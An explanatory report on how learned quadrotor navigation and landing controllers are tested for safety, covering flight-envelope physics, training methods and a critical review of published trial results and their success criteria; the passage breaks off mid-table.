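# Safety evaluation of drone navigation and landing controllers that use learned policies

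## Learned flight controllers and the flight envelope

A quadrotor is a small aircraft that flies and steers by varying the speeds of its four electric rotors. On most quadrotors, a hand-designed control law sets these speeds many times a second. Over the past decade, researchers have begun to replace part or all of that control law with a policy, which is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands. Some of these policies have beaten champion human pilots in races, but some also crash in conditions only slightly harsher than those in which they flew almost perfectly. To judge such a crash, an evaluator has to know what the aircraft could physically have done at that moment and what situations the policy's training had covered.

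### How a quadrotor moves

A rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed, so spinning 10% faster produces about 21% more thrust. The drone climbs when all four rotors speed up together, and tilts when the two on one side speed up and the two opposite slow down. Turning on the spot relies on a weaker effect: each rotor twists the frame in the direction opposite to its own spin. Two rotors spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, so speeding up the pair that spins in one direction leaves a small net twist.

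The drone's rotors cannot push it straight sideways, so it must tilt to accelerate, brake or hold its place against wind. Tilting points part of the thrust sideways and leaves less to hold up the weight, so the drone must also raise total thrust to keep its height. Height and sideways motion therefore both depend on the limited thrust of the same four motors.

A policy can take over at several levels of this process. At the highest level, it outputs waypoints (points in space a few metres ahead), and conventional software flies the drone to them. At a lower level, it outputs velocities. Below that, it outputs a total thrust and three body rates (the speeds of rotation about the drone's own axes), which a simple inner loop converts to motor speeds using a gyroscope. At the lowest level, it commands the motors directly.

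The type of command a policy outputs affects how well it flies when the model of the aircraft is wrong. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compares velocity, body-rate and rotor-thrust policies trained with the same network design and tested on the same paths. When the test simulator matched the training simulator, the rotor-thrust policies strayed 9 cm on average from the fastest path, the body-rate policies 12 cm and the velocity policies almost 2 m. The researchers then switched to a more accurate aerodynamic model and added a 20-millisecond delay. The body-rate error rose only to 15 cm, but at least one of the ten rotor-thrust policies crashed on each of the four racing paths, so testing only in the matched simulator would have ranked the least robust design first.

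In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar ordering on a different task, getting a fallen drone off the ground and back to a hover. In simulation, their body-rate policy succeeded in 95% of 5,000 episodes and a motor-speed version in 69%. Direct motor control can work on real aircraft, though. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) flew such policies on two racing drones, running the network on board 1,000 times a second.

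### Training by reward in a simulator

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In symbols, training looks for

π* = arg max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π* is the best policy, rₜ is the reward at time step t, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less, and E is the average over many simulated flights. Imitation learning, the main alternative, trains the network to copy an expert's commands. The expert is often a slower conventional controller that has information the drone will lack in flight.

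Training maximises average reward, which can favour a policy that crashes more often. Ferede and colleagues rewarded progress towards the next gate, and subtracted a little for fast rotation and 10 points for a collision. Their highest-scoring policy for the larger drone averaged 99 points per simulated flight and crashed in 2% of flights. A more cautious policy averaged 74 points and crashed in 0.1%. Because a collision subtracts only a finite number of points, a policy can make up for crashes by flying faster.

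Policies are trained in simulation because training takes millions of time steps and many crashes. This creates a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on a real aircraft. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics and scenery from flight to flight so that the policy learns to tolerate differences. Ferede and colleagues tested a policy trained without it, on one fixed model of the smaller drone. In simulation, the policy crashed in 0.6% of flights and typically passed 46 gates in twelve seconds. On the real drone, it passed between five and seven gates, at most one lap, while a policy trained with each physical parameter varied by up to 10% passed 38 or 39.

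Too much variation can worsen performance. With 30% variation, the same drone flew more slowly. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), which studies a palm-sized research quadrotor, reports that very wide randomization degraded control and very little randomization made the drone worse at holding its height. It recommends varying mass, inertia and motor behaviour by 10% to 20% in either direction.

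### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes, loads and winds within which a controller can keep the aircraft under control. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) connects leaving the envelope with loss of control, in which the aircraft and its controller can no longer hold or regain the intended motion. Mapping a quadrotor's whole envelope takes a lot of computation, so *FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a simulated navigation benchmark, describes each aircraft by two simpler quantities.

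The thrust-to-weight ratio is the maximum total thrust of the rotors divided by the aircraft's weight, and it limits how hard the drone can accelerate. Maximum angular acceleration is the largest torque the rotors can produce about an axis divided by the aircraft's moment of inertia about that axis, and it limits how quickly the drone can rotate to redirect its thrust.

A drone tilted at an angle θ holds its altitude when the vertical part of its thrust equals its weight. For a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 at full power, this means 1.5 × cos θ = 1, so θ is about 48 degrees. At steeper angles, it sinks. At 48 degrees, the sideways part of the thrust is √(1.5² − 1), or 1.12 times the weight, which accelerates the drone at about 11 m/s². The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

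| Thrust-to-weight ratio | Steepest tilt in level flight | Sideways force, as a multiple of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 34° | 0.66 |
| 1.4 | 44° | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 48° | 1.12 |
| 2.3 | 64° | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 73° | 3.35 |

That 1.12 has to cover both manoeuvring and wind. Suppose the drone flies at 5 m/s towards a wall while a steady tailwind pushes it with a force of half its weight. That leaves only 0.62 times its weight for braking, and the stopping distance grows from 1.1 m to 2.1 m. The drone also has to tilt before it can brake. With an angular acceleration of 100 rad/s², tilting from level to 48 degrees takes at least 0.18 seconds, during which the drone travels nearly another metre.

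Those figures are typical. Li and colleagues estimated an average ratio of 2.30 and an average tilting acceleration of about 100 rad/s² for 18 real quadrotors, five of which had ratios of only 1.4 or 1.5. Their 18 virtual aircraft, most of them scaled from research drones, averaged 3.47 and 824 rad/s². They observe that navigation algorithms typically assume the more capable kind of aircraft. If a developer tests a policy on that kind and sells it for use on the less capable kind, the same policy will operate in a different flight envelope.

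### What shrinks it

Even the 48-degree figure is optimistic, because at that tilt all four motors run at their maximum (saturation) and none can speed up to correct a disturbance. The controller can still turn the drone by slowing some rotors, but this reduces total thrust and the drone loses height.

A payload reduces a drone's ability to accelerate sideways by more than its weight suggests. A load equal to a quarter of the drone's weight lowers the thrust-to-weight ratio from 1.5 to 1.2 and reduces the available sideways acceleration by about 40%. In tests on a real drone, Zhao and colleagues recorded ten recoveries in ten attempts without a load and eight in ten with one. When they replaced the inner loop with a simpler one that did not compensate for outside forces, the drone recovered eight times without a load and four times with one. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, but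 the physics also predicts fewer recoveries with a load.

A draining battery has a similar effect. The thrust model in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) includes battery voltage because the same throttle setting yields less thrust as the voltage falls. If maximum thrust drops by 10%, a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.35 and the sideways reserve shrinks by 19%. Errors in the assumed voltage or mass also cause a steady difference between the thrust a policy commands and the thrust it gets. To address this, *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) varies the strength of gravity between simulated training flights, so the policy must learn to correct its thrust using measured velocity.

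Delay makes the motors' force arrive late without weakening it. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, a body-rate policy hovered without noticeable harm at delays of up to 60 milliseconds but crashed on a racing path with the same delay, so a hover test would have missed the problem. Gusts make the problem worse because the air can change faster than the drone can tilt. A gust that hits the rotors unevenly also twists the drone, and correcting this uses up the thrust differences that the controller needs for steering.

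Near the ground, a drone's rotors produce more lift at the same speed because the ground blocks their downward airflow and pressure builds up beneath them. In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this ground effect with a force sensor and in flight, and fitted the extra lift as a fraction of thrust equal to g₂/(h² + g₁), where h is the rotors' height and g₁ and g₂ are constants for the aircraft. When the drone tilts, its lower rotors gain more lift than its higher ones, which pushes it back toward level. This makes it harder to hold a tilt near the ground, as the drone must do to resist a crosswind.

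Flying over an edge disturbs a drone more than flying over a flat floor. *Direct Rotor Thrust Sensing and Feedback Control for Disturbance Rejection of Multirotors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a plate was moved under one rotor and withdrawn ten times. When the plate was withdrawn, the drone's nose overshot by about 10 degrees with a conventional controller and about 2 degrees with a controller that measured each rotor's thrust. A drone crossing the edge of a landing platform can experience the same disturbance, typically within one rotor diameter of the surface.

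### Little room to recover

A drone that tips over while landing has little space or time to recover. At 30 m it can fall for a second and still right itself, but at half a metre it reaches the ground in about a third of a second. The drone should also be level at touchdown, but a level drone has no sideways thrust to resist wind.

A drone flying between obstacles has little room to drift sideways while it recovers from a disturbance. Zhao and colleagues' drone, which can reverse its rotors and so has more control authority than most, needed about 1.3 seconds to return to a hover from the ground. In its successful real-world trials, it drifted sideways an average of 0.53 m in still air and 0.84 m in wind. The narrow gaps in Li and colleagues' benchmark are 0.85 to 0.90 m wide, which leaves less than half a metre on either side of the centre before subtracting the drone's own width. The comparison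 is rough because righting a fallen drone differs from correcting an upset in mid-air, but it suggests that a disturbance that would be harmless in open sky can cause a crash between two trees.

Safety engineers have terms for the steps from such a disturbance to an accident. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a simulated delivery drone as part of a system-theoretic hazard analysis. In an illustrative case, a drone descends to a doorstep in a crosswind. A loss is an outcome to prevent, such as a rotor cutting a bystander, the drone breaking, or the parcel never arriving. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, here moving sideways too fast to stop before touchdown. The wind is not a hazard because it belongs to the environment, and being near the ground is not one because every landing requires it. The loss scenario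 describes the causes and conditions: a gust arrives when the drone is one metre up, the policy tilts the drone too little, and the drone slides into the door frame. The inadequate tilt is the unsafe control action, a command that leads to a hazard in that context.

A controller's success rate is the share of test episodes that meet the evaluator's definition of success, which may not require staying within the flight envelope. If success means delivering a parcel within half a metre of the target, 19 such deliveries in 20 attempts give a success rate of 95%, even if the drone slid towards the door frame in some of them and happened to stop.

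### States that training seldom reached

Training adjusts a network on the states its simulated flights visit, roughly in proportion to how often they visit them. Ferede and colleagues started every training flight near rest, with tilts of at most 20 degrees, and ended it at a collision or a missed gate. As a policy improves under such rules, it spends less time close to these failures and is trained less on those states. The network's outputs there depend mostly on what it learned in other states.

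Learned policies sometimes work in conditions they were not trained on. Zhao and colleagues' policy took off from a sloping surface, although its training had never included one. In Ferede and colleagues' simulations, however, policies trained for one size of drone crashed in 99.8% to 100% of flights on the other size, even with 30% randomization, because the two ranges of physical parameters did not overlap. A policy's score on its own aircraft does not predict which of these outcomes will occur. Van Beers and colleagues make the related point that controllers in general can have weak regions of the flight envelope that stay hidden until a failure exposes them.

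The disturbances used in training can be much smaller than those an aircraft can withstand. Zhao and colleagues applied random forces of up to a tenth of the vehicle's weight. A drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 has enough thrust to hold its position against a steady sideways force about eleven times as large. If a gust pushes the drone with a force of half its weight, the motors can produce enough thrust to recover, but only a test can show whether a policy trained on the smaller range will command the right response.

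## Trials of learned landing controllers

Researchers have flown learned landing policies on real drones since at least 2017. In the first flights, drones descended slowly towards markers indoors, and in recent ones they have landed on platforms that roll in waves or slide across the floor. Success rates range from 50% to 100%, but each team defined a landing differently. One required gentle contact almost parallel to the deck, and another ended the test before the drone touched anything.

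### Two early trials

In *Autonomous Quadrotor Landing using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Polvara, Patacchiola and colleagues (2017) divided landing between two neural networks and a conventional shutdown routine. The first network kept the drone at a height of 20 m and moved it sideways until it was over a marker on the ground. The second brought it down, and the shutdown routine was meant to reduce motor power over the last few centimetres. Each network received four small greyscale images from a downward-facing camera and estimated how much future reward each available move would bring. The drone carried out the move with the highest estimate for two seconds, travelling about a metre at most, before the next choice.

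The descent network earned a point for entering a box 1.5 m on each side around the marker and lost a point for descending outside it. Entering the box also counted as success in the tests, so the scores do not measure the touchdown itself. Of 84,000 recorded training steps, only 343 earned the reward and 2,191 the penalty, so the researchers stored rewarded, penalised and neutral steps separately and drew a fixed share of each for every update of the network.

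In simulation, the descent network succeeded in 87% of trials, human pilots in 91% and a conventional marker-tracking program in 96%. When the researchers covered the marker with a dust-like layer, the tracking program's score on plain ground fell from 98% to zero and the network's from 89% to 51%. On a real drone, the descent network succeeded in 62% of 40 flights in four indoor spaces, and the marker-finding network in 5 of 10. Every missed landing was a timeout, and the drone never came down outside the pad. The researchers attributed most of the misses to changing light and strong drift, neither of which their simulator had modelled. A timeout is a mild failure while the battery lasts, but these drones flew indoors at half a metre per second or less, far from the limits of the flight envelope, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence of safety in harder conditions.

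Jiang and Song (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Strategy for UAV Autonomous Landing on a Platform*, worked only in simulation. Their policy received the drone's exact position and velocity relative to the pad and commanded its horizontal speed, while a fixed formula slowed the descent as height decreased. They turned off collisions with the pad, so the drone could pass through it and did not have to be reset after every crash. An episode ended when the drone dropped below 1 m, the height of the pad's upper surface, and they counted reaching that height as a landing.

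The paper claims "full success", but its only evidence is reward curves from training, and it gives no count of test landings. One of the three RL algorithms never learned the task, and another produced landings that the paper describes as not smooth. The simulated drone could not bounce, tip over or break a leg, so the experiment tested only whether a policy could steer the drone to a point.

### A platform in waves

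Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters*, trained a policy to land a drone on a boat without explicitly estimating the deck's position and motion. Most systems make that estimate first and then plan a descent to meet the deck. The policy receives the drone's velocity, orientation and rotation rate, and up to 25 distinctive points on the deck from each of two consecutive camera images. It commands a tilt, a heading and a total thrust, which a conventional autopilot carries out.

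The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning for 100 million steps, starting with a motionless platform. Once it landed in more than 90% of episodes, they added rolling, pitching and turning. They then raised the limit on vertical movement half a metre at a time, as long as success stayed above 60%, and lowered it if success fell below 20%. To imitate an unreliable camera, they removed the descriptions of a fifth of the points at every step and added noise to the rest.

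Their definition of success is the strictest in these trials. At touchdown, the drone must be within 1 m of the platform's centre horizontally and 0.2 m vertically. Its tilt must match the deck's to within 10 degrees and its velocity to within 1.5 m/s. A contact force above 10 newtons, about the weight of a 1 kg object, counts as a failure. If the contact is softer but outside one of the other limits, the drone may recover and try again.

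The researchers compared the learned policy with a model predictive controller, which repeatedly predicts the deck's motion and computes the best manoeuvre for the next few seconds. In simulated seas classed as "Very Rough", with the deck tilting up to 30 degrees and moving up to 5 m vertically, the model predictive controller succeeded in about 49% of 500 landings. The learned policy averaged 74% when the deck carried a printed tag with a layout used in training, and 63% when it carried an unfamiliar random pattern. The model predictive controller was designed for touchdowns on decks tilted by less than 5 degrees, so part of the gap may come from using it outside its intended range.

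The platform moved more gently in the real landings. A motorised rig rolled the landing pad by up to 20 degrees and moved it up and down by 0.25 m either way, once every five seconds. Of 358 landings on the rig, 209 (58%) met the touchdown criteria. The drone exceeded the tilt limit in 145 landings and the speed limit in 15. The success rate is 97% (347 landings) if it includes every landing in which the drone stayed on the platform, which the paper reports separately as "general success".

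The researchers then floated the pad in a pool and made waves by hand. Of 53 landings, 48 met the touchdown criteria, and the drone stayed on the pad in 52. This result is encouraging because the pad moved irregularly, unlike the smooth oscillations used in training. But its vertical travel was only 13 cm, and its roll was smaller than the rig's. All the evidence for landing in very rough seas comes from the simulator.

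A further experiment helps explain the crooked landings. The researchers trained a small separate network to estimate the deck's orientation from information inside the policy. The average error was about 7 degrees for the version that used random patterns, as in the real flights, and about 2 degrees for the version with a familiar layout. An average error of 7 degrees leaves little margin within a 10-degree tolerance. Angelis and colleagues also consider this weakness consistent with the tilt violations.

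### Targets that move along the ground

A drone landing on a platform that drives along level ground must match the platform's speed but does not have to handle a rising, tilting deck. *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Multi-Rotor Landing on Moving Platforms* (2023) splits this task into one-dimensional problems and trains each in increasingly difficult stages. The paper reports success rates up to 26% higher than those of an earlier deep RL method and includes tests on real hardware. In two comparison scenarios, its method performed about as well as a conventional controller. The policy did not control vertical movement, which the paper leaves to future work, so the results are evidence about how well the drone follows a platform more than about how hard it lands.

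In *Ask to Land*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that controls the descent to a target the user names in words. One image-recognition program finds the object that matches a phrase such as "black chair", and another marks its pixels to produce a mask, a black-and-white image that shows only the target's outline. The policy takes this mask, the position of its centre and the drone's own motion, and commands total thrust and body rates.

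Sun and colleagues trained the policy they flew in a simulator with differentiable equations, without using RL. Differentiable equations let the training program calculate how a change to the network would affect the reward, which RL can only estimate. The team also trained two RL policies and compared all three in simulation. On stationary targets, the RL policies succeeded in 94% and 90% of trials, close to the flown policy's 98%. On moving targets, the rates were 70% and 52%, compared with 92% for the flown policy. The flight results below therefore do not transfer to policies trained by RL, even though the inputs and commands are the same.

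A simulated trial succeeds when the drone comes within 0.20 m of the target's centre both horizontally and vertically. In real flight, the motors slow down when the drone meets that condition, and the trial succeeds only if the drone then stays at rest on the target. With stationary targets, the drone succeeded in 77 of 90 flights. It landed on shapes like those used in training in 29 of 30 attempts, and on other objects, such as books, chairs and a suitcase, in 48 of 60. Four of the failures were on the smallest object, which measured 20 by 28 cm.

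Most of the failures began with errors in the object's mask. The recognition programs missed the object, switched between outlines or had too few pixels to work with, so the drone steered towards the wrong point. In the other failures, the drone reached a small target but touched down off-centre, tipped over and fell. A test that scored only the distance to the target would have passed some of these flights.

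In the moving trials, the researchers pulled the platform by hand. The drone landed in all ten attempts at platform speeds below 0.5 m/s, all ten between 0.5 and 1 m/s, and nine of ten between 1 and 2 m/s. Ten flights per range are too few to show that faster targets are harder to land on, although the average landing error grew from 11 to 16 cm. Conditions were also favourable, because an indoor motion-capture system measured the drone's velocity and a laptop on the ground ran the networks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet addressed strong outdoor wind, cluttered backgrounds or fast targets.

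### When the mask is missing

If the recognition software fails to find the target, a policy of this kind receives an empty mask. In *Prompt Re-Specification and Target-Mask Availability in Mask-Conditioned Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui and Kim (2026) studied this failure in simulation. Their RL policy takes in the last three masks, a record of how the software obtained each one, and the drone's velocity and attitude, and it outputs a velocity command. The drone starts 10 m above the ground and has 30 seconds to reach a 1 m pad moving at up to 1 m/s. A landing counts as a success if the drone first makes contact inside the pad, regardless of its speed. First contact anywhere else counts as a crash.

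The researchers first changed the pad's appearance. With the original pad, the drone landed in 189 of 250 episodes and crashed in 13. With a banana design on the pad, it landed in 30 and crashed in 45, and most of the remaining episodes timed out. The recognition program, which was set to look for a "landing pad", found one in only 9% of images, down from 63%. When the researchers changed the description to "banana-printed landing pad", without retraining anything, landings recovered to 171, but crashes fell only to 33, still more than double the original number. The success rates alone, 76% with the original pad and 68% with the banana pad and new description, show a modest decline but not the change in how the drone failed.

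A second experiment tested the effects of missing and inaccurate masks separately. Tsui and Kim used another policy, trained on perfect masks in an easier version of the task. The drone landed in 165 of 200 episodes with perfect masks and in 3 of 200 with the recognition program's masks. When they corrected the position and size of the program's masks, it failed in all 50 episodes of an initial test. When they filled in only the masks that were missing while the pad was in view, it landed in 174 of 200. The policy's training included no missing masks, which probably made it unusually sensitive to them. Even so, the result shows that the average accuracy of the masks the program does produce is a poor guide to whether the drone will land.

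The recognition program found the pad in 96.5% of images that showed the whole pad, but in only 47% of those where the pad was partly visible or at the border. It also tended to miss the pad in several consecutive images. A tracking program can fill these gaps by estimating where the pad has moved since the last detection. Tsui and Kim compared their standard tracker with one that restarted at each new detection. In the final five seconds of flight, the restarting tracker produced a usable mask in 94.5% of images, compared with 83% for the standard tracker. But after the pad had left the picture for good, the restarting tracker still produced a mask in 30% of images, compared with 18% for the standard one. A policy that receives such a mask may steer towards a target that is no longer there.

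The policy landed in 253 of 300 episodes with the restarting tracker and 237 of 300 with the standard one. In a second set of 200 episodes per tracker, it landed in 155 and 146, respectively. The researchers concluded that the difference could be due to chance. In the second set, the policy did worse on stationary pads than on moving ones. With the standard tracker, it landed in 63 of 100 episodes with stationary pads and 83 of 100 with moving pads. A tester who skipped stationary pads because they seemed easier would have missed the condition in which the policy did worst.

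### Choosing where to land

In an emergency, a drone may have no marked pad and must first find a safe surface. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, used a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text, to choose the surface. A depth-estimation program finds flat areas in the camera image, and the model ranks up to five of them. Conventional software, which alone controls the motors, flies the drone above the top-ranked area. The model then examines a closer image and either approves or rejects the descent. The cycle can repeat up to ten times.

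The researchers first tested the system in two simulated scenes, each with one clear and one cluttered rooftop. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it landed safely in every run. In fog and rain it still succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs, while a system built on the smaller Mistral Large 3 succeeded in 30% to 90%. The researchers then started the GPT-5 system from 20 points across a simulated city, where the right choice was less obvious. Fifteen of the 20 runs (75%) ended safely, all on open rooftops. The drop from 100% came from the change in test locations, since the model and its instructions stayed the same.

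Two of the five bad outcomes were landings on rooftops crowded with ventilation equipment, and two were landings on highways. In the fifth, the drone used up its ten cycles and made a forced landing. It had spent six of those cycles over a highway, and in the tenth the model rejected a clear roof because it had misidentified pipes as birds.

The drone landed on highways partly because the model's instructions were to pick the least risky surface and never refuse, so it could choose a road when the camera showed nothing better. In one run, the model chose a highway in all five cycles. Twice a car appeared while the drone was moving into position, and the second check correctly stopped the descent. On the fifth cycle the road happened to clear, the model approved it, and the drone landed. Each check assessed only whether the road was empty at that moment, but a drone on a highway is safe only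 if the road stays empty.

Slow responses make this worse. GPT-5 took an average of 26 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 360 m. Each cycle requires two answers, and safe landings typically took about two cycles, so the drone would spend nearly two minutes waiting for the model. Other models were faster. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged under 4 seconds, but in the two simple scenes the system built on it landed unsafely more often than the one built on GPT-5.

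### Landing hazards in these trials

A drone that touches down too fast or at the wrong angle can bounce, tip or break, but few of these trials would have recorded such a landing as a failure. The table compares each team's criteria for a successful landing.

| Trial | Required position | Speed limit at contact | Tilt limit at contact | Must stay on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polvara and colleagues | Inside a 1.5 m box around the marker | None | None | No |
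| Jiang and Song | At the height of the pad | None | None | No |
| Angelis and colleagues | Within 1 m horizontally and 0.2 m vertically | 1.5 m/s | 10° | Reported separately |
| Sun and colleagues, real flights | Within 0.20 m horizontally and vertically | None | None | Yes |
| Tsui and Kim | Inside the pad at first contact | None | None | No |

If success is defined by position, dangerous landings can count as successes, as one of Sun and colleagues' simulations shows. They retrained their policy without the reward for slowing down near the ground. It still succeeded in 90% of trials, with an average error of 12 cm, but in sample flights the drone hit the platform at about 2 m/s, the speed it would reach in a fall from 20 cm. The paper describes such a landing as highly dangerous.

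Descending without a view of the target is a second hazard, and some loss of view is unavoidable. The camera in Tsui and Kim's simulation has a field of view of about 67 degrees, so a 1 m pad no longer fits in the image once the drone is below about 0.75 m. Recognition therefore becomes less reliable when the drone has little height left to correct a mistake. Training can prepare a policy for this loss of view. In *PerchRL*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded their policy for keeping a fast-moving, sloping platform in view and exposed it to interruptions during training. They report successful real flights on more than one type of quadrotor.

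Vertical platform motion makes a hard touchdown more likely because a rising platform's speed adds to the drone's. A drone descending at 0.5 m/s onto a deck rising at 1 m/s makes contact at 1.5 m/s, the maximum Angelis and colleagues allow. *Autonomous UAV Landing on Stochastic Maritime Targets*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, argues that RL studies often simplify the motion of ships' decks and identifies vertical motion as a main source of difficulty. The platforms in Sun and colleagues' flights stayed on the floor, and those in Tsui and Kim's simulation moved in a straight line at constant speed.

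Ground effect also acts on a drone just before it lands. The drones flown by Angelis and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues must have encountered it, but neither team measured its influence, and the equations Sun and colleagues give for their training simulator have no term for it. A policy could therefore handle ground effect on the tested platforms and still fail over one with a different shape, such as a narrow ledge.

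The last step of a landing is to stop the motors, and doing so at the wrong moment is an unsafe control action. Amazon delivery drones have crashed after their motors shut down in mid-air. In Sun and colleagues' flights, the motors slow once the drone is within 0.20 m of the target's centre, but one of the round targets had a radius of only 0.16 m, so a drone could meet that condition while its centre was beyond the target's edge. The policy does not receive this distance as an input, so a separate system has to measure it. Outside a motion-capture laboratory, that system would depend on the drone's own sensors. Jiang and Song ended each episode when the drone reached pad height, and Tsui and Kim ended theirs at first contact, so neither study tested the decision to stop the motors.

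## Trials of learned navigation controllers

A navigating drone has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles that it first sees from a few metres away. Researchers usually score the whole flight, which succeeds if the drone reaches the goal in time without hitting anything. Learned policies have had success rates from 0% to 100%. Some of this variation comes from differences in the surroundings and in the other software that helped fly the drone.

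### Finding a way round large obstacles

The policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* flies a 1.7 kg quadrotor with a forward-facing depth camera, which measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Fifty times a second, the network takes in a depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the direction and distance of the goal. It outputs a heading and the strength and direction of thrust. A conventional controller then rotates the drone to match these outputs.

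The "privileged information" is a map that exists only during training. For every point x in a simulated scene, the map gives T(x), the shortest travel time to the goal, which satisfies

|∇T(x)| · F(x) = 1

Here F(x) is the speed allowed at x, and the researchers set it lower near obstacles. The direction in which T falls fastest leads round a wall, even if the drone must first fly away from the goal. Training penalised the policy for departing from that direction. In flight, the policy must infer the direction from depth images alone. The researchers call their method reinforcement learning, but they trained the network through a differentiable simulator, much as Sun and colleagues did for their landing policy.

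The training scenes contained only spheres, cylinders and boxes, and the simulated drone was a moving point with no rotation. The researchers then tested the policy in 1,350 simulated flights through 11 photorealistic scenes, using a full model of the aircraft. It succeeded in 86% of the flights. An earlier policy that always faces the goal struggled with large flat obstacles, and a version trained without the map often ran out of time in hollows. All three policies did poorly in one scene, a mine with maze-like corridors, and that result is more useful for planning mine inspections than the average across scenes. The paper lists backtracking in such places as a remaining weakness.

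To teach the policy to correct errors in thrust, the researchers varied gravity during training, with a mean of 9.81 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s². The real drone needed a thrust command of about 1.15 times its weight to hover, because of effects such as battery drain and airflow around the frame. A policy trained with constant gravity commanded thrust exactly equal to the drone's weight, and the drone sank. The policy trained with varied gravity raised its command to as much as 1.3 times the weight, and the drone climbed to the goal. This is good evidence that the method works for the error this drone had. But a 15% error is about one standard deviation of the gravity values used in training, so training had covered it well, and the test does not show how the policy would handle a much larger error.

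In outdoor tests, the drone made 15 flights in a test arena and five among trees without hitting anything. The flights covered 589 m at up to 4 m/s and lasted just under five minutes in total. If the true collision rate were one flight in eight, there would still be about a 7% chance of 20 flights without a collision. The flights also stayed well inside the flight envelope. Even a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 can stop from 4 m/s in about 1.5 m, including the distance it travels while tilting.

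### A 56-gram drone with an event camera

The smallest drones cannot carry a depth camera of that kind. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) gave a 56-gram drone an event camera instead. Each pixel of an event camera records changes in brightness, so moving edges stand out and a blank wall produces almost no signal.

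About 13 times a second, the policy receives the last three event images, the bearing of the goal, and the drone's speed and turning rate. It commands a forward speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a turning rate of up to 1 radian per second, while the drone's firmware holds a fixed height. The policy therefore cannot move sideways or climb to avoid an obstacle.

The researchers trained the event-camera policy by reinforcement learning for 40 million steps in 34 minutes. Training was this fast because their simulator computes only the edges of obstacles and omits most surface patterns, such as posters or wall panels. They tested the effect of this omission in a more realistic simulator. The policy reached the goal in 25 of 30 plain rooms, and in 21 of 30 when the same rooms had floor markings, wall panels and windows. A comparison policy that received perfect depth images succeeded in all 30 plain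 rooms and 29 of the patterned ones. The obstacles stood in the same places in both tests, so the researchers attribute the event-camera policy's decline to the unfamiliar patterns, although 30 rooms are too few to measure the size of the decline well. Real flights can produce even more visual activity. In one recording, 66% of the pixels were active, compared with 15% in training.

The researchers then flew the policy in three indoor arenas with all sensing and computing on board. A flight counted as a success only if the drone reached a goal 5 to 10 m away without touching any obstacle. The drone succeeded in 5 of 5 flights among poles and boxes, 5 of 6 on a longer course with plants and screens, and 4 of 6 in a compact arena with tight passages. Both crashes in the compact arena happened inside cluttered pockets, a pattern Ou and colleagues had also seen in crowded simulated rooms.

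The limit on turning may be part of the reason. At 2.4 m/s, the policy's average speed in the plain simulated rooms, its tightest turn has a radius of 2.4 m, so the drone must slow down to turn inside a pocket. The flight counts alone cannot confirm that the compact arena was harder. If it had been no harder than the first, both crashes in those 11 flights would still have happened there about a quarter of the time.

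### With and without a supervisor

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a policy to fly through simulated forests by imitating a planner that had access to the position of every tree. The policy receives only colour and depth images from a camera with a 73-degree field of view, the drone's motion, the next waypoint and the last command sent to the drone. It outputs velocities and a turning rate. All the results come from simulation, at average speeds of little more than 1 m/s.

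The first version learned only from recordings of the expert. Its commands typically differed from the expert's by only 0.02 m/s on recorded flights it had not trained on, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the camera image or the goal typically changed the policy's command by 0.01 m/s, while replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85 m/s. The network had learned to repeat its previous command. An expert's command hardly changes from one instant to the next, so a policy that repeats itself matches the recordings almost perfectly, and no measure of agreement with them would have revealed that the drone hardly reacts to the trees.

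Lee then used DAgger, a method in which the policy flies, the expert supplies the command it would have given in each situation, and the network trains on those corrections. A supervisor took control whenever the drone came too close to an obstacle, flew too low, strayed from its path, pointed the wrong way, missed a waypoint or stopped making progress. It handed control back after two seconds on track. Lee also tested the policies without the supervisor.

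| Policy | Successes with the supervisor | Policy's share of the flying | Successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on recordings only | 148 of 201 (73.6%) | About 50% | 0 of 60 |
| After one round of DAgger | 166 of 201 (82.6%) | 63% | 38 of 180 (21.1%) |
| After two rounds of DAgger | 189 of 201 (94.0%) | 64% | 23 of 180 (12.8%) |

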